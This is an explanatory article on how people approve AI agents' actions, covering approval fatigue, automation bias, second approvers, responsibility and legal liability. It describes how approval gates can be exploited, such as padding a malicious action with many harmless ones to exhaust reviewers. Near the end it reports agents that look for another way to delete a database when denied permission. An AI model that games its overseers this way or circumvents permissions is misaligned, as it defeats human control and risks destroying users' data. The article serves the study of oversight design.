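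The drop in comments is weaker evidence. Reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most, but a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has less to write. The typical time from when a pull request was opened to when it was reviewed rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, but this includes the time before anyone looked at it, so it doesn't measure how long reviewers spent reading. Yu and colleagues also had no measure of code quality. The agents all received updates that year, so reviewers may have approved more because the agents were producing better work.

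Hospital software that warns doctors about risky prescriptions has a similar problem. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two possible causes. One is overload, when people's work is too heavy or too complex for them to deal with each alert properly. The other is desensitisation, when people stop noticing an alert they have seen many times. *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)* cites research in which clinicians became about 30% less likely to heed alerts with each additional alert during a patient's visit.

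If a company has two approvers, splitting the queue between them should relieve overload. It will do less to reduce desensitisation, because each approver still sees the same kind of prompt every day, though half as many of them.

### When users switch the approvals off

Some people deal with too many requests by turning them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents damaging or leaking files or being open to misuse that could have done so. The user's review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't make the effect of the command clear. (A few reports involved both.)

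So the most common failure of review was that nobody reviewed the action. According to the study, users accept this risk because the alternative is answering hundreds of prompts per session. In Anthropic's data, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users have at some point bypassed them or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

Among the reports that made clear whether the damage could be undone, 40% described at least some permanent loss. These figures don't show how often approval works, though, because people rarely report a deletion they prevented.

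Anyone adding a second approval should check who can switch it off. If only an administrator can remove the requirement for a colleague's approval, the colleague can still stop a developer who has disabled their own prompts. But a second prompt that the developer can also disable gives them another reason to disable both.

### Why people miss what they rarely meet

Even a rested approver may miss a harmful action because almost every other action is harmless. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment, in which Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

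Training doesn't remove the effect. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, it also occurs in radiologists and airport security officers, and researchers have found it hard to reduce.

People may miss rare targets for more than one reason. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes how people who keep answering "nothing there" get into the habit of giving that answer quickly, sometimes before they have finished looking. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, analyse the effect as a shift in *criterion*, the amount of evidence a person needs before saying that a target is there. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, compared 60 people who searched for either rare or common targets, and attribute most of the misses to drifting attention.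 The same approver could approve requests out of habit, explain away anything odd, and let their attention drift.

When approvers review requests one after another, harmful requests are even rarer for the second approver. In the earlier example, the first approver's checks cut the harmful share of requests from 1% to about 0.3%. The better the first approver, the less often the second sees a request worth rejecting. Sending each request to both approvers at once avoids this further drop, though harmful requests are still rare for both.

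Adding a partner may not eliminate the effect either. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies, including having two people search together. Detection improved only when they mixed in bursts of frequent targets and told people whether they had found them, which also caused more false alarms.

That seems to conflict with Cymek's mammogram-like experiments, in which pairs found far more rare targets than individuals did. But Cymek's participants searched separately, and a target counted as found if either person marked it, whereas people who search together may settle on one shared answer. Targets also appeared in 10% of Cymek's images, far more often than most approvers will see a harmful action. All of these experiments used images, so they give only a rough idea of what happens when people read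 commands.

### A model of a tiring approver

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, offers a formula for how an approver might tire. Let ℓ be the number of requests the approver has handled so far, and *C* their capacity, the number they can handle before their care starts to slip. Their reliability is then

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

With a capacity of 25, reliability is 100% for the first 25 requests. It falls by two percentage points with each further request, reaching 50% at the fiftieth and 20% at the sixty-fifth, and then stays at 20%.

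Turan used the formula to simulate an approver working behind an automated guard. The guard scores each action's risk, lets the low-scoring ones run and sends the rest to the approver. When it sent everything, 57% of the dangerous actions got through because the approver was soon exhausted. At the best setting, it sent 64% of the actions, and 42% of the dangerous ones got through. The guard made mistakes, but reducing the approver's workload more than made up for them.

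An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In the simulation, when the guard sent most routine actions to the approver, adding 50 harmless actions got the malicious one approved 40% of the time. When the guard sent only about a quarter of routine actions, the attack didn't start to work until the attacker had added about 100 harmless ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that Google DeepMind also expects attacks designed to cause approval fatigue.

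Turan assumed, rather than showed, that people tire in this way. The formula's numbers weren't fitted to anyone's behaviour, and the simulated approver never makes a mistake when fresh. The finding that too many requests can reduce safety follows from those assumptions, as Turan acknowledges. Two thirds of the simulated actions were dangerous, so we can infer little from the percentages about an ordinary queue.

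The available data on people are mixed. Anthropic's testers were far from perfect even at the start of a session. Radiologists' reliability seems to decline much less than the formula's fall from 100% to 20%. *Fatigue in radiology* describes a study of ten trainees working more than ten hours at a stretch. About 1% of their reports had a major discrepancy earlier in the shift, compared with 2% in the last two hours.

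### Should two approvers share the queue or both read all of it?

The formula can still show what follows if approvers do tire quickly. Suppose a company has two approvers, each with a capacity of 25 requests a day. Each catches 70% of harmful actions when fresh, whereas Turan's approvers catch them all, and 0.7 × r(ℓ) of them as the day goes on. Harmful actions are equally likely at any point in the queue, and neither approver influences the other.

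The company can split the requests, so that each action needs one approval, or require both people to approve everything. This is the share of harmful actions that would get through:

| Requests a day | One approver reviews everything | Two approvers split the queue | Both approve everything, in the same order | Both approve everything, in unrelated orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 34% | 30% | 12% | 12% |
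| 100 | 61% | 39% | 43% | 37% |

At 40 requests a day, having both approvers review every request instead of splitting the queue cuts the average share of harmful actions that get through from 30% to 12%. If they split the queue, each reviews 20 requests, never gets tired, and misses the usual 30%. If both review all 40, they let through 9% of the harmful actions among the first 25 requests. They then begin to tire, and by the fortieth request they would both miss a harmful action 26% of the time.

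At 100 requests a day, the gain from having both people review every request disappears. If they split the queue, each reviews 50 requests and 39% of the harmful actions get through. If both review all 100 in the same order, 43% get through, even though they do twice as much reading. From the sixty-fifth request onwards, each person is at the lowest level of reliability and catches only 14% of the harmful actions, so 74% of those in the last third of the queue get past both.

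When both approvers work in the same order, more bad requests get through because both are tired when they reach the same requests. They therefore tend to miss the same ones, even if they never speak or see each other's decisions. If they work in unrelated orders, one of them will sometimes be fresh when the other is tired, and the share that gets through falls to 37%, only two percentage points lower than if they split the queue. An approval tool that always shows the oldest request first will tend to give both approvers the same order.

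A lone approver with 100 requests would let 61% of the harm through. A second person helps whether the two split the requests or both review all of them, but splitting brings most of the benefit and leaves each person with half as much to read. A company with an overloaded approver should therefore consider giving some requests to someone else, or sending fewer, before it requires a second approval on every request.

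The daily volume at which requiring both approvals stops being better than splitting the queue depends heavily on how many requests a person can handle before tiring, which nobody has measured for this work. If that capacity is 25 and both people work in the same order, the volume is about 75 requests a day. If the capacity is 50, requiring both approvals is still slightly better at 100 requests a day, letting through 27% in the same order compared with 30% for a split queue. The formula also leaves out breaks and treats all requests as equally tiring, whether they rename a file or rewrite the payment system.

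In the model, having one approver start at the top of the queue and the other at the bottom would cut the share of harm getting through from 43% to 32% at 100 requests a day. A trial in English breast cancer screening tried this with real experts. Two readers normally examined each batch of 30 to 50 women's mammograms in the same order, according to *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*. In the trial, one of them read some batches backwards, so that any lapses late in each reader's batch would affect different women.

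*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* reports that the change was not effective at the 46 centres that took part. The readers may not have tired enough within a batch for the order to matter, or their lapses may have come at unpredictable moments. Either explanation would be a reason to doubt that trained people become less careful as steadily as the formula assumes. But these readers had set aside time for the work, whereas many people who approve agents' actions must answer a hundred requests that interrupt other work.

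## Why approvers accept an agent's mistakes, and why a second one may too

A rested approver with only one request to review can still approve a harmful action because the agent's explanation sounds right. Research on automation bias mostly involves people doing several tasks at once, but *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that the bias also appears when people have only one task.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two forms of automation bias, errors of commission and errors of omission. An *error of commission* is following wrong advice from the machine. Suppose an agent asks to refund 300 customers for late deliveries and writes "All 300 orders arrived late", although 40 came on time. An approver who believes this and approves the refunds makes an error of commission. An *error of omission* is missing a problem because the machine didn't flag it. If the agent lists the total and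 the currency as points to check, the approver may check both but never ask whether some customers have already had a refund. Errors of omission are harder to guard against, because everything on the screen may be true.

People defer more when an answer is hard to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that the strength of the bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. The evidence on time pressure is mixed.

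The effect can be large even among specialists. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. Part of each drop comes from losing correct advice, so the drops overstate the harm the wrong suggestions did.

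### Checking a coding agent's work

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each supervise a coding agent through six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed the automatic checks in two others. In the remaining two it contained a *silent defect*, meaning it passed the checks but broke one of the requirements. Participants knew the checks covered only basic functionality.

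They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a result. For 34 of the 43 they didn't fix, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking of their own beyond the required checks, but in 23 cases it was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. One task was to add up a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing it with a cancelled charge was sensible but did not reveal the defect. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have revealed it, because the balance should have been zero. Participants produced evidence of this kind in 35 cases, though in five of those they didn't realise what it meant.

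The overall success rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Participants fixed 75% of the refund defects but 8% of those in another task. No group reviewed the same code believing a person had written it, so we can't tell how many misses came from trusting the agent and how many from the difficulty of the work.

Seeing the agent fail seemed to make people more alert, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the contrast is suggestive at best. If it holds up, approvers' care just after an incident is a poor predictor of how carefully they will review requests a few months later.

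### What a convincing explanation does

People often judge an answer by how it looks. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), users take fluent writing and citations as signs of accuracy, and experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent browsed the web to answer questions, such as how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. In one study, participants judged finished answers using different summaries. They caught 39% of the wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The comparison is rough because the questions differed between summaries.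 But people who accepted a wrong answer often gave the same reason, that the agent's process looked reasonable.

The researchers then built the list into a new interface and tested it against the old one. Participants judged 77% of answers correctly with the new interface and 73% with the old, which is no clear improvement. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the old. The green ticks may have contributed, because the interface ticked off any requirement that the agent's own record listed as met, even if the record was wrong.

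Explanations can also improve people's decisions. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 radiologists 20 cases each. Radiologists who saw a model's diagnosis with its step-by-step reasoning were about 12 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. Those who saw a list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification, did no better than the group without AI.

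However, the reasoning didn't clearly help radiologists reject bad advice. When the model's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed them 30% of the time if they saw the reasoning and 31% if they saw little more than the diagnosis. With the list of five, they chose the model's wrong first suggestion 80% of the time. The model was right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step. One analysis that allowed for this still favoured the reasoning, but another, limited to cases where every format was equally right or wrong, found no significant benefit. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors got much less help from models when the answers were biased, and adding the models' reasoning didn't fix this.

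These results may differ because some explanations make the AI's answer easier to check than others do. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the answer was easy compared with doing the task alone. For example, "I verified the supplier's new bank account" gives an approver nothing to check. If the agent instead writes "The supplier confirmed the account in this email" and links to the email, the approver can see within seconds if somebody else sent it.

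### Looking without taking it in

A person can also appear to search carefully and still miss what a machine has missed. In *Lean back or lean in?*, 44 students inspected images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults, and the analysis covers 42 of them. Some worked alone, while others received boards that a robot arm had supposedly inspected first, with red marks around the defects it had found. As in Cymek's mammogram-like experiments, participants moved a small window over blurred images to see them clearly, so the software could record where they looked and for how long.

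For the first three quarters of the session, the robot's marks showed every defect. In the last quarter, they left out five defects. People working alone found 4.2 of those five on average, while people checking after the robot found 3.3, so they missed about twice as many.

Yet both groups uncovered around 90% of each board, spent about the same time on it, and reported making a lot of effort. The paper's explanation is that the robot's partners kept moving the window but paid less attention to what it showed. It compares them to pilots who look at the autopilot's mode display without noticing that the mode is wrong for the situation.

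Nobody measured attention directly, so this is an interpretation. The people working alone may simply have been in better practice, because they had spent an hour finding defects themselves while the others had defects pointed out to them. With only about 20 people in each group, the size of the effect is uncertain.

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) is more reassuring. It tracked the eyes of 32 software professionals as they reviewed human-written code, some of it labelled as AI-generated. Participants scanned the labelled code as thoroughly as the rest and spent longer on it, up to 60% longer when it was complex. They showed no sign of complacency, and perhaps some extra suspicion. But the study didn't measure whether they found the faults in the code, and they may have missed some, as the circuit-board inspectors did despite looking for long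 enough.

### Several approvers, one persuasive account

When approvers all read the same account from the same agent, one misleading sentence can fool all of them, even if they never talk to each other or see each other's decisions. This may be why the pairs of students who monitored a flight aid together missed as many of its errors as students flying alone.

In the earlier example, agents propose ten harmful actions a month and each approver misses 30% of them. Suppose the agent's account of four of them is wrong but convincing, and an approver who reads it misses 60% of those four. Nothing misleads approvers about the other six, and each approver misses 10% of those. Each approver still misses 30% overall, but two approvers who both read the account let through 1.5 harmful actions a month, instead of the 0.9 expected if their misses were independent.

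A third approver who reads the same account would bring the number down to about 0.9. The company could get the same result with two approvers if the second one saw the raw action and its predicted effect instead of the agent's account, and missed 30% of both kinds. Some approvers will do worse without the agent's help, but in this example withholding the account helps as long as the second approver misses fewer than half of the harmful actions.

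Agreement among the approvers can also be misleading, because the agent may have convinced all of them. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bias in the Loop* that when several people review the same AI suggestion, their rate of agreement can overstate the quality of their work.

Removing the shared account won't make approvers fully independent, because people find some of the same things difficult. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, people who worked without AI were right 77.8% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority of three would have been right 87.4% of the time, but groups of three were right only 82.1% of the time. Among people who had AI help on the first 15 cases and then worked without it, groups of three came closer to the result expected from independent errors, at 93.2% compared with 95.8%. Experience with AI therefore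 doesn't necessarily lead people to make the same errors, at least once they can no longer see its answers.

### Would a different person notice?

The argument so far leaves out differences in what approvers know and how readily they believe a machine. A sceptical second approver may doubt an agent's account that a more trusting first approver believed.

Beck and colleagues provide good evidence that people's attitudes to AI affect how well they check its work. They had 2,784 people check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. About 1,200 of them had answered questions about their attitudes to AI at least a week earlier. The more sceptical participants accepted fewer wrong figures and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more correct figures. That would be a serious drawback at an approval gate, where nearly every request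 is sound.

Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% of participants made no clear difference in the experiment, and neither did making the first three suggestions all right or all wrong. But participants rejected fewer suggestions, good and bad, when rejecting one required them to supply the correct figure. An approval tool that requires a long justification for "reject" and none for "approve" might have the same effect.

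Approvers need knowledge as well as scepticism to catch some of an agent's mistakes. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those they could recognise only by understanding the rules for which emissions count. A second approver who knew no more would probably miss most of the same errors, however sceptical they were. In the coding study, beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. A company choosing a second approver should therefore look for someone who understands what the action will affect, and shouldn't assume that whoever uses agents most is the best reviewer.

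Expertise also has limits. When the suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly. An approver in a different role helps most if they also have a different source of information. For example, an accountant who checks a refund against the ledger can catch a false claim that they would have believed from the agent's summary alone.

A company could also give each approver an analysis from a different model. In simulations of how people judge online information, *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (2026) found that giving each person a separate AI prediction worked more reliably than adding expert review to a shared one. But the simulated predictions were independent, and real ones may not be. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) argues that people who consult the same few models take on those models' errors, and that switching providers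 doesn't help if the new model has similar biases. In Yang's test, the two AI judges missed the same harmful actions far more often than independent judges would have.

### A legal duty to keep people aware

Article 14(4)(b) of the EU AI Act mentions automation bias by name. It requires providers of high-risk systems to supply them in a way that enables overseers to "remain aware" of their possible tendency to rely too much on the system's output. Laux and Ruschemeier believe the Act is the first EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. Unlike Article 14(5), Article 14(4)(b) doesn't require a second person.

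Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that awareness of the bias is enough. A provider may display a warning and treat the duty as met. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but the company using the system controls the workload and the training, which also affect the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act should be read as requiring measures that work, because Article 14 says that oversight must be effective. One possible measure is to have people decide before they see an AI's recommendation, since research cited in *Trusting the Tool* found that they then rely on it less.

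A 2025 trial suggests that people remain vulnerable to AI mistakes even after extensive training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that covered evaluating AI output critically. Each diagnosed six fictional patients and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the suggestions contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others.

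The gap was probably about twice as large on the three altered cases, since the other three contained no deliberate errors. Every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so the results show that training didn't eliminate the bias, but not whether training reduced it.

Pushing awareness further could instead lead people to reject too much. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that, to comply with the duty, providers may design systems that encourage this. The false rejections would then harm the company using the system and anyone the decision affects.

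The duty will also be hard to enforce. A single bad approval rarely proves automation bias, because it usually takes many decisions to show a bias, and often nobody knows what an unbiased person would have decided. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts, who might check the time stamps of approvals for signs of inattention. Time stamps would not have exposed the circuit-board inspectors, who spent as long on each board as the people who found more of the defects.

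## Keeping each approver responsible

A time stamp can show who approved an action and when, but not whether that person thought it was their job to check it. People use "responsibility" to mean having approved the action, thinking it was one's job to check it, or being legally liable for it.

An approver may *feel obliged* to check. They may also be *answerable*, meaning that someone can later ask them to explain what they did. And they may be *legally liable*, meaning that a court can punish them or make them pay. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) similarly distinguishes responsibility, a duty to do a task, which people can take on themselves, from accountability, an obligation to justify a decision, which often comes from the law or an employer.

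Suppose the furniture company responds to a fraudulent payment by requiring three approvals instead of one. The log now records three names for each payment, so three people are formally answerable for it. But each of them knows that two others will look, and may feel less obliged to check, much as the listeners in Darley and Latané's experiment were less likely to get help when they thought others could hear. If all three check less carefully and another bad payment gets through, each can truthfully tell the company that they relied on the others. Legal liability may hardly change, because a supplier or customer who loses money will usually pursue the company, however many employees signed.

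### One named reviewer instead of a whole team

Meta found a way to get code reviews done sooner without adding approvals. Its engineers can ask a whole team to review a change instead of choosing one person, and they often do this when they change another team's code and don't know whom to ask. Only one team member has to accept the change. Rigby, Rogers and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation*, suspected that these changes were waiting because everyone on the team expected somebody else to review them.

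In spring 2023, an experiment at Meta randomly divided 12,500 authors into two equal groups. When authors in one group assigned only a team to review their work, software also assigned one person, picked at random from the three ranked highest by the company's recommendation system. The process stayed the same for the other group.

Naming an individual cut the time in review by 11.6%. This includes time a change spends waiting for a reviewer or under review, but not time its author spends reworking it. Reviewers looked at each change for about as long as before, so they didn't seem to be rushing. Changes that already had a named reviewer took no longer than usual, although one developer worried that the new assignments would take time away from other reviews. Meta then extended the system to every change assigned only to a team.

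Rigby and colleagues attribute the improvement to a weaker bystander effect, but people may also be less likely to overlook a personal notification than one sent to a team. The trial measured speed but not how many defects reviewers caught, and someone who feels obliged to answer quickly may still not look carefully. Because each change needed only one acceptance, the trial is evidence about how to staff a single gate, such as a GitHub release that any of six people can approve, but not about whether to add a second gate.

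About a third of the predictive power of Meta's reviewer ranking came from how long a candidate had spent looking at the same author's earlier changes, and only about 5% from whether the candidate had written code in the same files. Ranking reviewers this way is good for finding someone who will respond, but it may keep sending an author's work to the same few colleagues, which would do little to prevent collusion.

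Authors who choose their own reviewers may not pick the people who have time. In another experiment by Rigby and colleagues, the system moved less busy reviewers up the list of recommendations. Authors then picked the top name for 20% of changes instead of 30%, because they skipped people who lacked the right experience.

### Does having to explain a decision make people check?

Naming an approver makes that person answerable but may not make them check more carefully. Kupfer and colleagues asked 93 people, mostly students, to act as personnel managers. For each of two jobs, participants chose five of ten applicants using a dashboard that rated each applicant's suitability. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrated another because it didn't recognise an academic title. Participants could find these errors only by opening the applicants' details.

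A control group read an explanation of how the dashboard worked. Another group also read that such systems make errors and that participants should check all the relevant information. The remaining participants read instead that data-protection law required them to verify the ratings, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning.

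| Average per participant | Control | Warned about errors | Told they were responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Detailed pages opened, second job | 8.4 | 14.8 | 9.9 |
| Suitable applicants chosen, first job (of 5) | 4.1 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| Suitable applicants chosen, second job (of 5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.2 |

Participants who read about their responsibility reported feeling more responsible, but they didn't check significantly more than the control group. The warning about errors worked better on some measures of checking. Neither instruction led to better choices, perhaps because the task was easy enough for every group to average more than four out of five.

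Kupfer and colleagues offer an explanation from earlier research, in which people performed better when they were responsible for how they decided, but not when responsible for the outcome. This explanation doesn't fit their own experiment perfectly, since participants expected questions about their reasoning. They also suggest that everyone in a laboratory expects some kind of evaluation, which would shrink the difference between the groups. With only about 30 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit.

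Flight simulations give mixed results too. Kupfer and colleagues cite one in which people checked an automated aid more, and made better decisions, when they were responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, tested professional pilots and found that imposing accountability made no significant difference. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and their use of the automation were more likely to double-check it. Careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable, so this doesn't show that the feeling caused the checking. Wilkins notes that most research on accountability concerns people dealing with other people, and little covers work with automation.

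Asking approvers how they decided can reveal carelessness sooner than tracking outcomes. Suppose an approver handles 100 requests a month, of which one is harmful. Someone who misses 30% of harmful actions lets one through about every three months, while someone who approves everything unread lets one through every month. A manager who looks only at outcomes could take most of a year to tell them apart. A manager who picks one approved payment and asks "Which document did you compare the amount with?" might find out that afternoon that the careless approver has no answer.

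The questions can also become a formality, because an approver who must write a reason for every decision will soon paste in "Checked, looks fine" each time. Asking about a few randomly chosen decisions takes less time and is harder to prepare for. The manager should ask about approvals as well as rejections, because people who have to justify only their rejections have a reason to approve.

### Two responsible people: a defect or a goal?

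Suppose an agent asks to delete a customer database, and Ana and then Ben approve the request. Both are responsible according to two recent mathematical papers co-authored by Pavel Naumov, but one paper treats this as a defect in the process and the other treats it as a goal.

Both papers count people as responsible for harm if they had a way to prevent it whatever the others did. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, define this for people who decide one after another, each knowing the earlier decisions. Let *γ* mean "no harm occurs" and let *sᵢ* be the choice of person *i*. If harm did occur, person *i* is responsible when, given everyone's earlier choices,

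∃*sᵢ* ∀*sᵢ₊₁* … ∀*sₙ* *γ*.

In words, person *i* had some choice that would have avoided the harm for every possible choice by the people after them.

With stacked gates, the deletion goes ahead only if both Ana and Ben approve, so either could have stopped it by rejecting. Jiang and Naumov call this diffusion of responsibility and consider it undesirable, because each person can leave the problem to the other and blame the other afterwards. They use the term for any outcome with two or more responsible people, whether or not anyone feels less obliged to act. In *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, Mohsen and Naumov (2026) say a process has *k-oversight* if at least *k* people or agents are responsible for every harmful outcome, so the stacked gates have 2-oversight. They have in mind AI agents that watch over one another, so that if one makes a mistake or goes rogue, another can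 still prevent the harm.

Now suppose that either approval is enough. If Ana approves, the database is gone before Ben can act. But Ana couldn't have guaranteed its safety by rejecting, since Ben might still have approved. By this definition nobody is responsible, which Jiang and Naumov call a *responsibility gap*. They give the example of American states where a condemned prisoner gets clemency only if a board and the governor both support it. If the board refuses, the governor can't overrule it, but the board couldn't have saved the prisoner alone.

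Mohsen and Naumov also discuss another definition, *seeing to it*, which makes a person responsible if they took the step that removed the last chance of avoiding harm. It gives different answers:

| What happened | Who could have guaranteed safety? | Who removed the last chance of safety? |
|---|---|---|
| Both must approve; Ana approves, then Ben | Ana and Ben | Ben |
| Either can approve; Ana approves first | Nobody | Ana |
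| Either can approve; Ana rejects, then Ben approves | Ben | Ben |

Suppose a person is responsible for an outcome only if they remove the last chance to avoid it. When people decide in turn, only one of them can do that, so on this view 2-oversight is impossible however many approvers a company adds.

The two papers use the same definition, though, so their disagreement is about what happens when several people have the power to prevent harm. Mohsen and Naumov value the extra chances to stop it, while Jiang and Naumov worry that people won't use them. The mathematics can't settle this because it doesn't include effort. Ana counts as responsible whether she studied the request for ten minutes or clicked after two seconds. In the experiments on shared checking, people sometimes checked less when they had a partner, but pairs often still caught more than individuals did.

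The proofs are still useful for designing a chain. Jiang and Naumov show that having people decide in turn, in any order, can't remove diffusion that exists when they all decide at once, because anyone who could block the action still can. A company could leave only one person responsible by having Ana advise and Ben alone decide, but it would then lose its protection against a dishonest Ben.

Mohsen and Naumov measure how much oversight a process can support by finding the smallest number of avoidable missteps that lead to harm. With two stacked gates, harm requires two missteps, but if either approval is enough, it requires only one. Reassigning people under the either-approval rule therefore cannot make two of them responsible. They also prove that if a process can support *k*-oversight, *k* people are enough to provide it.

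An override can remove this responsibility. If an administrator can release an action that Ana or Ben has rejected, neither of them can guarantee safety by rejecting it. If both then approve a harmful action, nobody is responsible under the definition. That seems too lenient, since Ana and Ben approved the action without any pressure from the administrator, but the override is a real weakness. The same problem arises if an agent can take a rejected request to a different approver.

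### Blame without power

The mathematical definition also leaves out what people know. Ana counts as responsible if she could have clicked "reject", even if nothing on her screen showed the harm. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in roughly this position a *moral crumple zone*. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, this person absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it, and so protects the system and the company behind it. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where an indicator light led operators to believe that a valve had closed when it was stuck open.

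A second approver can also easily be blamed for a decision they had little chance of making well. Suppose they see a one-line command, have a hundred more requests waiting, and hear from their manager whenever a release is late. They have a "reject" button, but they are poorly placed to judge when to use it, and the log will show that they approved. Adding a third approver on the same terms gives the company one more person to blame. IBM has warned that putting humans in the loop amounts to "liability laundering", according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*.

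Blame can also fall on someone who did have some power. In 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. A few months earlier, Uber had cut the crew in its test cars from two people to one. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The safety driver, whose phone had been streaming a television show, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The driver could have braked, so this isn't a pure case of a moral crumple zone, but Uber chose to have one person watch, for hours, a car that rarely needed help.

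### What an approver risks in law

In 2026, an approver's personal liability depends mainly on general law, which differs between countries. A company usually has to compensate outsiders for harm that its employees cause through carelessness at work. In many countries the injured person can sue the employee too, but normally has more to gain by suing the company. Some countries also limit how much an employer can recover from a careless employee. For an ordinary failure to catch a problem, an approver is probably more likely to be fired than to lose a lawsuit.

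Newer laws on AI mostly put duties on companies. The EU AI Act's oversight duties, for example, don't fall on the individual employee who oversees the system. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that it caused the harm autonomously. The rule stops a company from blaming its agent, but doesn't settle how the company and its approver should share the blame.

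A careless approval may also fail to protect the company legally. EU data-protection law gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing. Kupfer and colleagues note that rejected job applicants could invoke this right by claiming that human oversight was insufficient and a machine had in effect screened them out. A company could face the same claim if three people signed off without properly reviewing the decision.

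### Tracing every action to one person

Amazon's security division prefers to make one person answerable for everything an agent does. Its vice-president Eric Brandwine told Lyons (2026), in *Why Amazon hates 'human-in-the-loop' AI governance*, that people who approve agents' actions again and again start by doing a good job, then an okay one, and soon a poor one. Brandwine would keep such approvals for cases that absolutely need them. (Another part of Amazon reportedly added reviews by senior engineers after outages, which the company disputes.)

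Brandwine calls the alternative "accountability end to end". As The Next Web describes it, every agent has its own identity, and the log records the person it acted for. Whoever deployed the agent is responsible for any outage its scripts cause, even if nobody approved them. Because the log names only one person, nobody can blame another approver. The aim is to make people think before they deploy an agent, when they can still change its task. This could prevent some harm, but Amazon hasn't published any measurements of whether it does.

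Recording an owner's name in the log does not stop an agent once it is running. People may behave better because they fear losing their jobs, but agents have no such fear. Brandwine describes agents that, when asked to upgrade a database, fixate on deleting and recreating it. If an agent lacks permission to delete the database, it looks for another way to do so. The company can use the log to find the owner, but by then the data may be gone.

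Amazon therefore also limits what its agents can do. It bans some destructive actions outright, caps each agent's access, and generates narrower rules for each task. Brandwine says it also helps to tell the agent why an action is forbidden. None of these measures is foolproof.

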